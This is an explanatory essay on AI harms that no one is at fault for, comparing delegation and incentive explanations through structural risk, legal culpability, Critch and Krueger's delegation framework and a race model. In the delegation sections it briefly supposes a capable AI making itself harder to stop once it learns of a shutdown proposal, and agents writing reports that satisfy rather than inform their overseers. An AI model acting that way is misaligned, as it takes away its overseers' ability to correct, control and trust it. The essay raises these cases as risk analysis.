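# Delegation or incentives? Two explanations of AI harms that are nobody's fault

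## What is an AI harm without a culpable actor?

A harm involving an artificial intelligence (AI) system has no culpable actor when no one intended it and everyone took as much care as others could fairly have demanded of them. Many AI harms do have a culpable actor, such as a fraudster who clones a voice to empty someone's bank account, or a company that sells a medical chatbot it never tested. In the harder cases, each person did something reasonable, or close to it, and the result was still bad.

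Two common explanations for such cases are the way people hand tasks over to AI systems and the competition and pressure they are under when they do so. These explanations suggest different remedies, so it matters which is right, or whether both are.

### Accidents, misuse and structure

In the late 2010s, writers on AI risk usually divided it into misuse and accidents. Misuse is the unethical use of AI, most clearly when people intend harm, as when someone fakes a video to cause political disruption. An accident occurs when an AI system behaves in a way its makers did not intend, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and crashes. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) found this division useful but too narrow. It directs attention to the person who misused the tool or the system that failed, which is often only the last link in a long causal chain. Policy then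 focuses on ethics guidelines, limits on obviously dangerous technology, and punishment for the guilty.

So the two researchers proposed a structural perspective alongside the other two. Social scientists use "structure" to mean the situation people act in, including their incentives. AI can change that situation. If it helped one state find another's hidden missile submarines, even a state with purely defensive aims might feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis. The situation can also change what people do with AI. Before a fatal crash in 2018, Uber engineers switched off a test car's emergency brake because they feared it would make the car look worse than its competitors.

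Their main illustration is the European railways of 1914. Armies moved by rail, on timetables so tightly interlocked that a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent reading of the First World War, leaders under this constraint made largely defensive decisions without knowing what the others would do. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them, so neither "accident" nor "misuse" describes how they may have helped turn a crisis into a general war.

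As Zwetsloot and Dafoe noted, scholars still argue about how much the railways mattered. The historian A. J. P. Taylor called the conflict a "war by timetable". In the scholarly forum *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), Marc Trachtenberg doubted that military machinery had overwhelmed the politicians, though he did find leaders in Germany, Russia and France thinking along similar lines. Dale Copeland and Stephen Schuker held Germany responsible. Copeland thinks its leaders preferred a continental war, before Russia grew too strong, to a limited punishment of Serbia. According to 1914-1918-online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War*, the debate over the war's origins has run for over a century and no consensus has lasted long. The example shows how a technology that works as intended could help cause a disaster, but whether the railways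 did so in 1914 is an open question.

### The counterfactual test

One way to tell whether a risk is structural is to ask what would happen if one actor behaved differently, such as if a hacker lost access to a tool or an engineer became more careful. If the danger would mostly go away, it makes sense to focus on that person, but if it would stay about the same, the cause lies in the situation. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare the second case to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

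Dafoe also co-wrote a later version of the test, published by the AI company Google DeepMind. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) divides the dangers of AI into four areas. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match skilled people at most kinds of task.) It keeps misuse and splits accidents into misalignment, where an AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, and mistakes, where it causes harm without knowing. The fourth area is structural risk, which is harm from the interplay of several people, organisations or AI systems that nobody could have prevented just by changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment or safety controls. Alignment here means how closely an AI system's aims match those of the people it is supposed to serve. The 2025 category is narrower than the 2019 one, which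 considered only changes to a person's conduct: it also excludes any harm that better alignment or safety controls in a single AI system would have prevented, even where no one person's conduct would have made the difference.

The test is hard to apply because it depends on what would have happened in a world nobody has observed, so people who agree on the definition can still disagree about every case. In the 1914 example, if Copeland is right, a different policy in Berlin would have prevented the war, so the war was not structural, whatever role the railways played. If Trachtenberg's parallels hold, a change in Berlin alone might have done much less to prevent it.

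Writers also disagree about whether "structural" names a kind of risk at all. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, which Whittlestone co-wrote, treats it as a way of looking at any risk, including accidents and misuse. On that view, it makes sense to ask how much structural causes contribute to a given danger, but not what share of AI risk is structural. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* does sort risks into misuse, malfunctions, and "systemic risks" that arise from widespread deployment across society and the economy, but it warns that these categories overlap.

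### What it takes to be at fault

In their overview of structural risks, Shah and colleagues describe them as harms in which "no single agent is at fault". This is a different condition from the counterfactual test, under which a harm is structural if changing any one actor's behavior would not have prevented it. Suppose five factories each dump enough waste to poison a river on their own. The river would still be poisonous if any one of them had stopped, so the harm is structural by the counterfactual test, but all five owners are to blame. Now suppose a nurse gives a patient a standard drug and the patient has an allergy that nobody could have known about. The harm would not have happened if the nurse had acted differently, yet nobody is at fault.

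A culpable actor is someone who intended the harm or fell below the care that others could fairly demand of them. Criminal law has worked out the degrees in detail. The *Model Penal Code*, a template that many US states have adapted for their own criminal law, has four:

- **Purpose:** the person aims at the result.
- **Knowledge:** the person is aware that the result is practically certain.
- **Recklessness:** the person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk.
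- **Negligence:** the person should have been aware of such a risk and was not.

Recklessness and negligence require a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would have acted in the same situation, but in everyday life people blame each other for much smaller lapses.

Knowledge matters here because it covers side effects that a person foresees but doesn't want. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, gives the example of a man who plants a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. He has no wish to kill the passengers, but he knows that they will almost certainly die if the bomb goes off. Lawyers call this oblique intent, and in England it can be enough for murder.

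With this in hand, three situations that people often lump together come apart.

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" for cases in which nobody is at fault. As *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) recounts his argument, a machine that learns may act in ways its manufacturer could not foresee, and society must then either ban the machine or accept that no one is responsible for what it does. This argument fits the legal definition of negligence, since people cannot neglect a risk they had no reason to know about. But a manufacturer that cannot predict a particular act may still know that the machine sometimes behaves unpredictably. Ashton therefore thinks that foreseeability might be enough to make an algorithm's owner negligent, even where it would not prove intent.

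In other cases many people were each slightly at fault. Helen Nissenbaum, who studies the ethics of technology, called this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that responsibility becomes hard to locate. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of large-scale AI risks by accountability, includes a type for harms where "no one is uniquely accountable". Its real-life example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from various companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market in minutes. The word "uniquely" lets this type cover both a crowd of blameless people and a crowd of mildly careless ones. The careless people deserve some blame, but far too little to account for the harm. Critch and Russell distinguish both cases from what they call willful indifference, where the makers of an AI system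 are culpable because they knowingly let the damage happen in pursuit of profit or influence.

Sometimes one person was plainly at fault, but nobody can find out who. When a car's brakes fail, investigators can check whether the manufacturer installed them properly, an example from *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025). Faults in a trained AI model are harder to trace. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) applies Nissenbaum's problem to such models and points out that their many contributors are "folded into a single artifact", so that one skewed guideline for ranking the model's answers can affect every copy in use. If somebody wrote that guideline carelessly, the harm has a culpable actor, even if there is no evidence of who it was. Counting such cases as faultless would exaggerate how many harms are nobody's fault and excuse whoever wrote the guideline.

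### The quarrel over the word "accident"

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the AI researcher David Krueger attacked the older division of AI risks into accident and misuse for how it treats blame. ("X-risk" is existential risk, the danger of human extinction or something comparably bad.) He wrote that "misuse" is the wrong word because almost nobody wants to destroy the world, and that "accident" is also wrong because it suggests to him that nobody could have seen the harm coming. He expects reckless and negligent deployment by people who should have known better, most of them somewhat selfish and willing to accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves.

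Many of the replies were about English usage. John Wentworth said that "accident" made him think of painfully obvious risks that no one had dealt with, as in industrial accidents. Steven Byrnes gave the example of a driver who shuts his eyes on a dare and "accidentally" goes through the front door of an IKEA, and noted that the official commission on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident assigned lots of blame. Rohin Shah, later the lead author of the DeepMind paper, said the complaint applied instead to "structural", which sounds as if no one in particular did wrong, whereas people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them. Olivier Coutu took the other side, pointing out that road-safety specialists are dropping "accident" because it seems to excuse the driver.

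Krueger granted that Shah had a good point. He worried that talk of accidents makes people think developers just need to be more careful, when incentives will keep pushing them towards less caution. He still maintained, "A known side-effect is not an accident." He also clarified that he objected less to either word than to the choice between them, and Byrnes agreed on this point. Byrnes gave the example of two countries that each use a very capable AI system to win a war, with humanity dying in the crossfire. Each system does what its side wanted, and neither side need be a "bad actor".

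Apart from what "accident" connotes, there is a substantive disagreement about how much caution others can fairly demand of developers under competitive pressure. Seb Farquhar suggested in the same thread that a great deal of harm may be negligent but unintended, falling between accident and misuse. By the definition of culpability above, such harm does have a culpable actor, and a known side effect has one even more clearly. But the legal standard compares people with a reasonable person in their situation, and that situation may include a rival. If a developer who slows down simply loses the market to one who does not, slowing down may leave the world no safer. On Krueger's view, others can still demand quite a lot of caution. He lists misaligned incentives among the likely causes and still says the developers should have known better. Someone who thinks others can demand little will find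 many more harms without a culpable actor. Definitions can't settle this disagreement because it is about what people owe each other under pressure.

Whittlestone's co-author later offered a looser scheme, in reply to a critic who thought their post had called the Uber crash an accident too quickly. In this scheme, harm can come from malice, incompetence or incentives, and often comes from a complicated mixture of all three. Labelling each harm by what "mostly" caused it adds little, since it is unclear what "mostly" means. This seems right, and it lets people discuss what caused a harm before they agree on whom to blame.

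### Two explanations

When nobody intended a harm and everyone took reasonable care, malice doesn't explain it and incompetence explains little. Incentives still might, and so might the way people divide work between themselves and their machines, which the three-part scheme of malice, incompetence and incentives omits.

Delegation means handing a task, and some of the decisions in it, to an AI system. The person or organisation that delegates is the principal. An AI agent is an AI system that acts on a principal's behalf, such as a program that chooses and orders a family's groceries. According to the delegation account, harms without a culpable actor come mainly from how people delegate to AI systems: who instructs which system, who understands it and who can stop it.

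The incentive account holds that harms without a culpable actor come mainly from the competition, security fears and market pressure under which everyone involved is acting. It uses two ideas from economics. An externality is a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision, such as the sleep neighbours lose to a loud party. An equilibrium is a situation in which nobody can do better by changing course alone. At a concert where everyone is standing, anyone who sits down can't see, so everyone stands, though all would be more comfortable in their seats. Robert Jervis, who introduced the forum on 1914, teaches his students a game in which each player does best by refusing to cooperate and both end up worse off, and he writes that a student occasionally asks, "Who put the people in this situation?"

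Some harms can be explained either way. Critch and Krueger sort delegation into four patterns, according to whether one or many principals use one or many AI systems, and Shah and colleagues would class most failures of the many-to-many pattern as structural. Three questions remain: which account better predicts where these harms will occur, which leads to remedies that work, and whether the two are rivals, so that evidence for one counts against the other, or describe different parts of the same process.

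## How can handing tasks to AI systems cause harm that nobody intended?

People who delegate a task to an AI system give up some of the decisions in it, and they often lose track of how the system makes them. This can cause harm even when the system works as designed and everyone who uses it means well. Critch and Krueger (2020) gave the most detailed early version of the delegation account in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. The paper covers how AI could lead to human extinction and what technical research might prevent it, but they expected many of the same principles to apply to smaller harms.

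They chose the word "delegation" over "alignment", the term most researchers used at the time. The meaning of alignment is fairly clear when there is one AI system and one person, but much less clear when a system has to be aligned with several people who disagree. It is also unclear whether a group of systems is aligned when each one serves its own user or only when the whole group behaves well. The word "delegation" also keeps attention on the humans who hand over the task and remain accountable for it.

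### Four patterns and three abilities

Critch and Krueger sort delegation by how many humans and how many AI systems take part, and they always name the humans first:

- **Single/single:** one principal uses one AI system.
- **Single/multi:** one principal uses several AI systems.
- **Multi/single:** several principals share one AI system.
- **Multi/multi:** several principals use several AI systems.

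A company counts as a single principal if it is organised well enough for an AI system to treat it as one person. AI systems count as separate when much more information flows within each one than between them.

In every pattern, people need three abilities. Comprehension is the ability to understand how an AI system works and what it will do. Instruction is the ability to tell it what it should do. Control is the ability to keep or regain hold of the situation when comprehension and instruction fail, for instance by shutting the system down or repairing it. Critch and Krueger treat control separately from instruction because pulling the plug, though arguably an instruction itself, overrides all the other channels.

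### One purchasing agent, then many

A furniture maker that hands the buying of timber to an AI agent is an example of single/single delegation. The head of purchasing needs to know, for instance, if the agent responds to a temporary discount by filling the warehouse. She also has to tell it what she wants, and "buy timber cheaply" leaves out a lot that a human buyer would take for granted, such as avoiding a sawmill that is about to go bankrupt. If things go wrong anyway, she needs to be able to cancel orders and cut off the agent's access to the company's money in time. Critch and Krueger quote the mathematician Norbert Wiener on this point. He wrote in 1960 that someone who programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity could go bankrupt, surrounded by bottles nobody will buy, before finding out that production should have stopped months earlier.

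Suppose the firm adds more agents, so that one forecasts demand, one bargains with sawmills and one books lorries. The forecasting agent raises its estimates a little in case timber runs short, and the bargaining agent orders a little extra for the same reason. Either increase alone would have caused little trouble, but together they leave the firm with far more wood than it can use.

To catch this, people have to understand what the agents tell each other as well as what each one does. Critch and Krueger suggest arranging the agents in a hierarchy, like the staff of a company, with reports at each level that humans can read. But they warn that if developers reward agents for reports that satisfy readers, the agents may learn to satisfy readers without informing them. Instructing the agents also gets harder, because telling each one to serve the firm does not tell it how to avoid interfering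 with the others, so a person or another system has to coordinate them.

Control changes the most when there are many agents. A safe way of shutting down one agent may be unsafe when people apply it to all of them at once, just as a hospital can manage with one doctor out sick but not with all of them out. Shutting down only some agents can be worse, because those still running may depend on those that stopped. A pilot can normally take off safely, but not while the air traffic controllers are on strike. If someone at the furniture maker stops the bargaining agent but forgets the freight agent, the freight agent will send empty lorries to the sawmills. Critch and Krueger listed difficulties with this part of the problem but offered no research directions for it.

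In the multi/single pattern, several furniture makers form a buying group and share one agent. Comprehension mostly carries over, since a tool that explains the agent to one firm can explain it to five. The exception is privacy. With a very capable system, a member who suspects a fault may hesitate to propose a shutdown if the system could learn of the proposal and make itself harder to stop. (This is far-fetched for a program that buys planks, but Critch and Krueger had much more powerful systems in mind.)

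The members have to negotiate the agent's instructions. They may want different things, or they may want the same thing but disagree about the facts, such as whether timber prices will rise or fall. They then need a plan they can all accept without settling the disagreement. They also have to decide who may stop the agent. If stopping it takes a unanimous vote, a firm that spots a danger may not persuade the others in time. If any member can stop it alone, one could threaten to cut off everyone's supply, or the firms might stop the agent so often that it is not worth sharing.

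In the multi/multi pattern, each furniture maker has its own buying agent and each sawmill has a selling agent. One morning, a rumour of a timber shortage leads a few buying agents to order early to protect their firms, which pushes up the price. Other agents take the higher price as evidence that the shortage is real, and they order too. By lunchtime several small firms have committed to prices they can't afford, although there was plenty of wood. Each agent did roughly what its principal would have wanted, given the information it had.

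To foresee this, a firm would have to understand its rivals' agents, which the rivals have good reasons to keep private. Each agent would also need instructions that let it serve its own firm without doing too much damage to the rest. Critch and Krueger give the example of self-driving cars. Each car has to protect its passenger well enough to keep the manufacturer's customers while respecting other cars, and together the cars have to avoid causing traffic jams. Control is also limited, because each furniture maker can switch off its own agent but nobody can stop the whole market, and a firm that drops out alone has no timber.

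### Why better systems can make this worse

Critch and Krueger think that progress on the simplest pattern helps research on the others, because whatever scientists learn about one person and one system is useful for understanding many. But it doesn't solve the problems of the other patterns once systems are deployed. Suppose a breakthrough lets an AI system serve a single user very well. The better the system is, the sooner companies will sell it to many users. The result is multi/multi delegation, which nobody designed the system for.

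They use a thought experiment to show why speed matters. In it, ten years from now, half of all people can think a thousand times faster than today. Science and diplomacy might advance much faster. But if the industries that sped up most were polluting ones, they could wreck the environment very quickly, and the upheaval might tempt many people to seize power. These harms could happen without any change in people's values, because events would move faster than institutions could respond.

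Critch and Krueger leave open whether people will cope, and they give historical examples on both sides. Their hopeful examples are the Montreal Protocol and the internet. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which banned chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, in 1987, only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. Engineers agreed on the internet's basic protocols without any formal hierarchy. Their examples of failure are the flash crash of 2010 and the First World War, in which military tactics lagged behind weapons such as the machine gun. Zwetsloot and Dafoe used the same war to illustrate the pressure that states put on each other, while Critch and Krueger use it to illustrate leaders' failure to understand their own tools. Critch and Krueger acknowledge that a handful of historical examples can't settle which outcome is more likely with AI. They argue only that it would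 be wise to work on multi/multi delegation before the world needs the answers.

### Where the blame goes

Even when only one principal and one machine are involved, there can be nobody to blame for a harm. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the idea that people are responsible only for what they control. To have control, they must know the relevant facts and be able to choose freely among suitable alternatives. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes this control to the user through the operating manual. Someone who burns down the house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

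A machine that keeps learning while in use fits neither case. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. It learns by trial and error, so some errors are part of how it works. A human supervisor could not have stepped in either, because a computer that runs 16 lifts in a 90-floor building handles too many variables too quickly for a person to follow. In Critch and Krueger's terms, comprehension and control failed, although the instructions were fine.

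Adding more people also makes it harder to tell who is responsible. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, described this problem of many hands among government officials who each have a part in the same decision, before Nissenbaum applied it to computing. He thought individual officials could still be responsible, and preferred to ask what each person caused and how far they did it by choice. He rejected the common answers of working out responsibility from the chain of command or assigning it to the group as a whole, because he thought both distort what responsibility means.

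According to a review of his book *Restoring Responsibility* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Thompson holds the people who design an institution most responsible. He also holds junior officials partly responsible, based on what an average official could have achieved in their place. In the buying group, this would mean scrutinizing whoever decided that the agent could spend without approval more closely than the clerk on duty when it did.

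People often blame the clerk instead. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a person to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. When an automated system fails, the nearest human operator may take the blame even if they had little power to prevent the failure, and this protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer it from the level in another tank. That tank stayed full throughout, so they wrongly believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps that were supposed to cool the reactor. The press blamed human error, and the official commission wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident "except for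 human failures".

Elish accepts that the operators made serious mistakes, but they were working from wrong information. Managers had also known about a clogged pipe for weeks and chosen not to shut down the reactor. The accident is therefore good evidence that a bad interface can make competent people look like the culprits. It is weaker evidence that delegation, rather than incentives, explains the harm, because the managers had also cut corners on valve tests to save time and money.

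In a more recent case, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018 after engineers had switched off its emergency brake. A safety driver was at the wheel to watch the system and take over in an emergency. When Elish wrote, the driver faced possible manslaughter charges. Observers who look only at the person nearest the machine may blame someone when nobody is at fault, or blame the wrong person and stop looking.

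### Can the law still trace the harm to someone?

The same difficulties arise in law when AI agents create other agents. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) imagine a user who asks an AI agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates sub-agents, which copy vast amounts of copyrighted material. By 2026, commercial developer tools routinely created sub-agents.

The copyright owner then has trouble finding anyone to sue, since the agents are not legal persons. The user gave a general, lawful instruction, knew nothing about the copying, and had no practical way to supervise it. The developer can point out that the product has many legitimate uses. Mukherjee and Chang call the result an "accountability chasm" and think it is much worse with many agents than with one.

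Even so, they believe that courts can often trace the harm back to human choices. A court would examine how the system works, treating its goals as evidence of what the people behind it intended, its ability to predict consequences as evidence of what they could foresee, and its safety features as evidence of how much care they took. The court would then map who and what influenced the outcome, and divide the blame among the developer, the firm that adapted the system, the firm that deployed it and the user. This might well expose a careless developer, but it can't do so if everyone's choices were reasonable.

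Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, is more doubtful that fault can be traced. In her example, a company in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on a free American model, and the chatbot gives patients false information. The local company's liability may be fairly clear, but the American developer's is unsettled. Victims rarely have access to the evidence needed to prove negligence or show what caused the error.

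The European Union has revised its product liability rules partly for this reason, though it never adopted a separate law on AI liability. Tran sees a broader shift towards strict liability, under which a company pays for certain harms whether or not it was careless, and towards schemes that compensate victims without looking for fault. These approaches compensate victims but don't settle whether anyone was culpable.

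An AI agent may outlast its principal. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* describes an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harms someone, a court may find no living person to hold responsible. The paper draws on maritime law, which lets a court seize and sell a ship when its owner is out of reach. A court could similarly seize an AI agent's money or halt its software. That would compensate the victim, and perhaps stop the harm, without identifying a culprit.

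### The reply that someone chose to delegate

A simple objection to the idea of a responsibility gap is that somebody decided to let a learning machine run the lift, knowing that such machines make mistakes. That person can answer for the decision even if nobody could have predicted the particular mistake.

The objection has a long history in law. Mukherjee and Chang describe how Roman masters could let their slaves manage a fund and do business with it. A master owed the full amount of any deal a slave made on his orders, but only up to the fund's value for deals the slave made while managing it. He was liable even for deals he had not foreseen, because his liability came from having delegated.

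Matthias concedes in his footnotes that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning lift without proper warnings, but he calls this a separate question and adds that there may have been no safer kind of lift to sell. He also argues that statistics don't help to assign responsibility, because knowing that 97% of lifts perform almost perfectly is no guarantee against errors. This seems hasty, since people often hold each other responsible for statistical risks, as when a driver speeds past a school and hits a child. The driver could not have known that he would hit a child, but he did know that speeding there was dangerous.

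The objection therefore closes many responsibility gaps, especially where the principal had a decent alternative. If the furniture maker could have kept its human buyer at little cost, but instead gave an untested agent unlimited access to its bank account, it was careless. The objection is weaker when the alternative is worse, as in another of Matthias's examples, a program that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas with no experienced pathologist. The program sometimes tells healthy people that they have cancer, because its programmers sensibly decided that missing a real cancer would be worse. Some patients suffer as a result, even though somebody chose to delegate and the choice was a good one.

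It is weaker again when many principals delegate. Each firm in the timber panic may have chosen a well-tested agent and set a sensible spending limit. The damage came from the combination, which none of them chose. They may also have had little choice about using an agent if competitors with faster buyers were taking all the best wood. So it is hard to judge the decision to delegate without knowing what pressure the firms were under.

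### Incentives inside the delegation account

Critch and Krueger rely on such pressures themselves. They explain why single/single delegation does not last with what they call the multiplicity thesis. According to this thesis, soon after people find a way for one principal to delegate effectively to one powerful AI system, others will probably have incentives to share control of the system or to copy what it can do.

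They describe four ways this could happen. One system could end up with several principals, either because outsiders will want a share of control over something so powerful, or because its creators, who agreed on everything while success was uncertain, may fall out over how to use it. The number of systems could also grow, because the creators can make money by selling copies and rival research groups have commercial and intellectual reasons to build their own versions. All of these involve ordinary incentives except the quarrel among the creators, which could start from an honest disagreement.

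Incentives appear again in their causal diagram of how AI could lead to human extinction. The last step before extinction, which they call Tier 1, is the deployment of an AI technology that changes the Earth at least as much as humanity has, that no group of humans can stop, and whose effects humans can't survive. They sort these deployments first by whether a single team of developers was mainly responsible. If one was, they ask whether it failed to recognise how powerful the technology was, or that humans could not survive it. If the team understood both, they ask whether the deployment happened against its wishes. If the team was willing, the deployment was voluntary.

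The case where no single team was responsible comes closest to a harm that is nobody's fault. In one example, one group deploys a powerful AI system that lacks some crucial ability. Another group publishes an algorithm, and the system learns the missing ability from it, so neither group built the dangerous system on its own. Even if some people in both groups see what might happen, each group may have good reasons of its own to carry on, much as countries keep burning fossil fuels.

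Tier 2 covers the social conditions that make such deployments more likely. These are races between developers, AI systems displacing humans from the economy, humans growing weaker through dependence on machines, and a breakdown in honest discussion of the risks. (Critch later turned the economic condition into a story, the Production Web, about companies run by machines.) Critch and Krueger expect a race to raise the risk of every kind of Tier 1 deployment. Hurried teams check less and have weaker security, and a military team that is losing might deploy something dangerous in desperation.

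In this picture, failures of delegation directly cause the harm, and competition is one cause of those failures. Incentives also shape how people delegate. Critch and Krueger imagine AI systems that make profitable deals too fast for humans to follow. Businesses and governments could require human review and lose some of the profit, or let the systems run and risk losing control. Even if a system were easy to supervise, its owners might assign too few people to the job, to save time or to avoid being accountable.

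The way developers handle delegation can also change incentives. If they get better at making one system obey one principal, they may feel safer about deploying it early, which would speed up a race. If they find good ways for several parties to control one system together, each party has less reason to race for a system of its own. Someone can therefore accept the delegation account and still think that incentives matter, as long as the details of delegation also have an effect of their own.

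### What the account predicts

Critch and Krueger do not propose a test of this account, but the three abilities they describe suggest one. It would compare two groups of furniture makers that have the same customers, rivals and profits at stake, and differ only in how they delegate. If the account is right, the two groups should cause different amounts of harm.

The amount of harm should depend on what the interface shows. Staff who can see what an agent plans to buy, why, and how confident it is should catch more bad orders than staff who see only a green light. Harm should also grow with the number of systems, probably faster than proportionally, because it depends on how many of them can affect each other. Three agents form three pairs and thirty form 435, although in practice many pairs would never interact.

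Speed should matter even when the agents and their goals stay the same. If every agent had to wait an hour after a price change before ordering more, someone would have time to call a sawmill and ask whether there really was a shortage. Harm should also fall when people can intervene. However, a switch that stops only one of several connected agents could do more damage than no switch at all, which the incentive account gives no reason to expect.

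The delegation account would be hard to defend if changes like these made little difference until the incentives also changed. That could easily happen, because staff with sales targets might approve every order without reading it, and firms might switch off a delay that cost them money, as Uber's engineers switched off a brake.

It is also hard to change how people delegate while keeping their incentives fixed. Researchers have tried to separate the two mathematically, in models called delegation games, but in a real market they affect each other. If all the furniture makers adopt the hour's delay, none of them is put at a disadvantage, but a firm that adopts it alone will lose the best timber to its rivals.

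## How can competition cause harm that nobody wants?

The incentive account starts from the pressure of competition. Competitors take risks they would rather avoid because they expect to lose customers, money or a war to a rival who takes those risks. For example, a furniture maker may drop a sensible delay because its rivals have none, even if it understands its buying agent perfectly and can stop it at any moment.

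The two directions that Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish involve delegation to different degrees. When AI changes the situation people are in, harm can follow with hardly any delegation. When the situation changes how people build and use AI, the harm usually comes through how they delegate.

### How AI changes the situation

A nuclear-armed state deters attack by being able to retaliate after a first strike. Missile submarines help it do this because they are hard to find. AI that could find them, as in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's example, would weaken this deterrent, and the same data processing might expose other missiles and command systems.

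In a 1978 article, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Robert Jervis explained how even peaceful states can be drawn into harmful competition that none of them wants. Many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less safe. Those states respond in kind, and the first state may end up no safer than before. This can happen even if neither side is aggressive, because neither can be sure what the other intends now or will intend under its next government.

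Jervis thought the dilemma was worst when attacking is easier than defending and outsiders can't tell which one a state is preparing for. A system for finding submarines meets both conditions. It favors whoever attacks first, since the victim may have nothing left to retaliate with. It also looks the same whether its owner wants it for a surprise attack or only for protection if war breaks out.

Here is an example, with invented numbers, of how this could push a government to strike. Suppose that in a crisis, a government rates the harm it would suffer from being struck first at 100, and from peace at 0. While its rival's submarines are safe, they would retaliate if it struck first, so it rates the harm from doing so at 95. The expected harm from waiting is 100 multiplied by the chance that the rival attacks, so the government should wait unless it puts that chance above 95%.

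Now suppose AI has made the submarines easy to find, and striking first would mean a loss of only 40. The government does better by striking if it thinks an attack is more than 40% likely. If the rival has the same technology, both can make this calculation, and each knows that the other can. Each therefore has a reason to think the other more likely to attack, even if both would much prefer peace.

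In this example, humans decide whether to fight. They might make every other choice too, while the AI system only sorts sensor data, and does so correctly. The system need not even exist, because a government might feel the same pressure if it just feared that its rival had one. Understanding, instructing and controlling AI systems better would do little to help. This makes the example the clearest case for the incentive account, but it is hypothetical, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that its plausibility remained to be seen.

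They see a similar problem in computer security. Many analysts worry that AI will help attackers more than defenders. If so, states will feel more pressure to break into each other's networks before a crisis starts, and to escalate quickly once it does. Their economic examples don't involve hostility. If AI gives large companies a growing advantage over small ones, for instance, markets may end up with a single dominant firm even though every AI system works as intended.

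### How the situation changes what people do with AI

The Uber engineers who switched off their test car's emergency brake were under pressure from inside the company as well as from competitors. They wanted to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of closing the self-driving unit. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system for the crash, but investigators later found that the car had detected the pedestrian early enough for the brake to have prevented the crash. Zwetsloot and Dafoe accept that more and better engineers might have helped, but those engineers would have worked under the same pressure.

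Governments face competitive pressure too. Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, knew that autonomous weapons could cause serious accidents. He thought the United States would adopt them only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed". A legislature or court can impose the same safety rule on every competitor within a country, but no authority can impose one on all countries.

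*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) extends this reasoning to AI that far exceeds human abilities. If falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable, officials might tolerate a 10% or higher chance of losing control of such a system. A race would also encourage secrecy, which makes it harder for rivals to work together on safety research and for the public to debate the risks.

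### A model of a race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) used a simple mathematical model to show how far such pressure could go. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team also chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

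A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with an e of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an e of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Skill matters more compared with cutting corners when the maximum capability, µ, is large, because teams then tend to differ so much in skill that dropping precautions gains them little.

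Suppose two teams have µ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. If both choose the same safety level, each wins half the time. A team that lowers its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by about 0.01. Each extra win is worth s, so the team gains about 0.01 × s. However, in the half of races it would have won anyway, its AI is 0.01 more likely to cause a disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.01 × ½.

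While s is above ½, the gain exceeds the loss, so both teams keep cutting. They stop at s = ½, where neither can do better by changing its own choice alone, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With n teams, the same reasoning gives s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

Both teams would be better off if they had agreed on full precautions. Each would still win half the races, and there would be no disasters. But a team that takes full precautions alone wins only one race in eight. Its rival wins the rest at a safety level of ½, so the chance of disaster falls only from 50% to about 44%. The careful team also halves its own chance of success, from 25% to 12.5%. The risk is therefore largely structural by the counterfactual test.

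More rivals make the race more dangerous. With five teams instead of two, the teams would choose a safety level of 0.2, which makes the chance of disaster 80%. Lower enmity makes the race much safer. Two teams with e = 0.5 take full precautions, as long as they know nothing about anyone's capability.

Information makes things worse in this model, which surprised its creators. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster for two teams with µ = 1:

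| What the teams know | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks the weaker it is, because it has no chance of winning without them. At full enmity, even the strongest possible team takes only half of full precautions.

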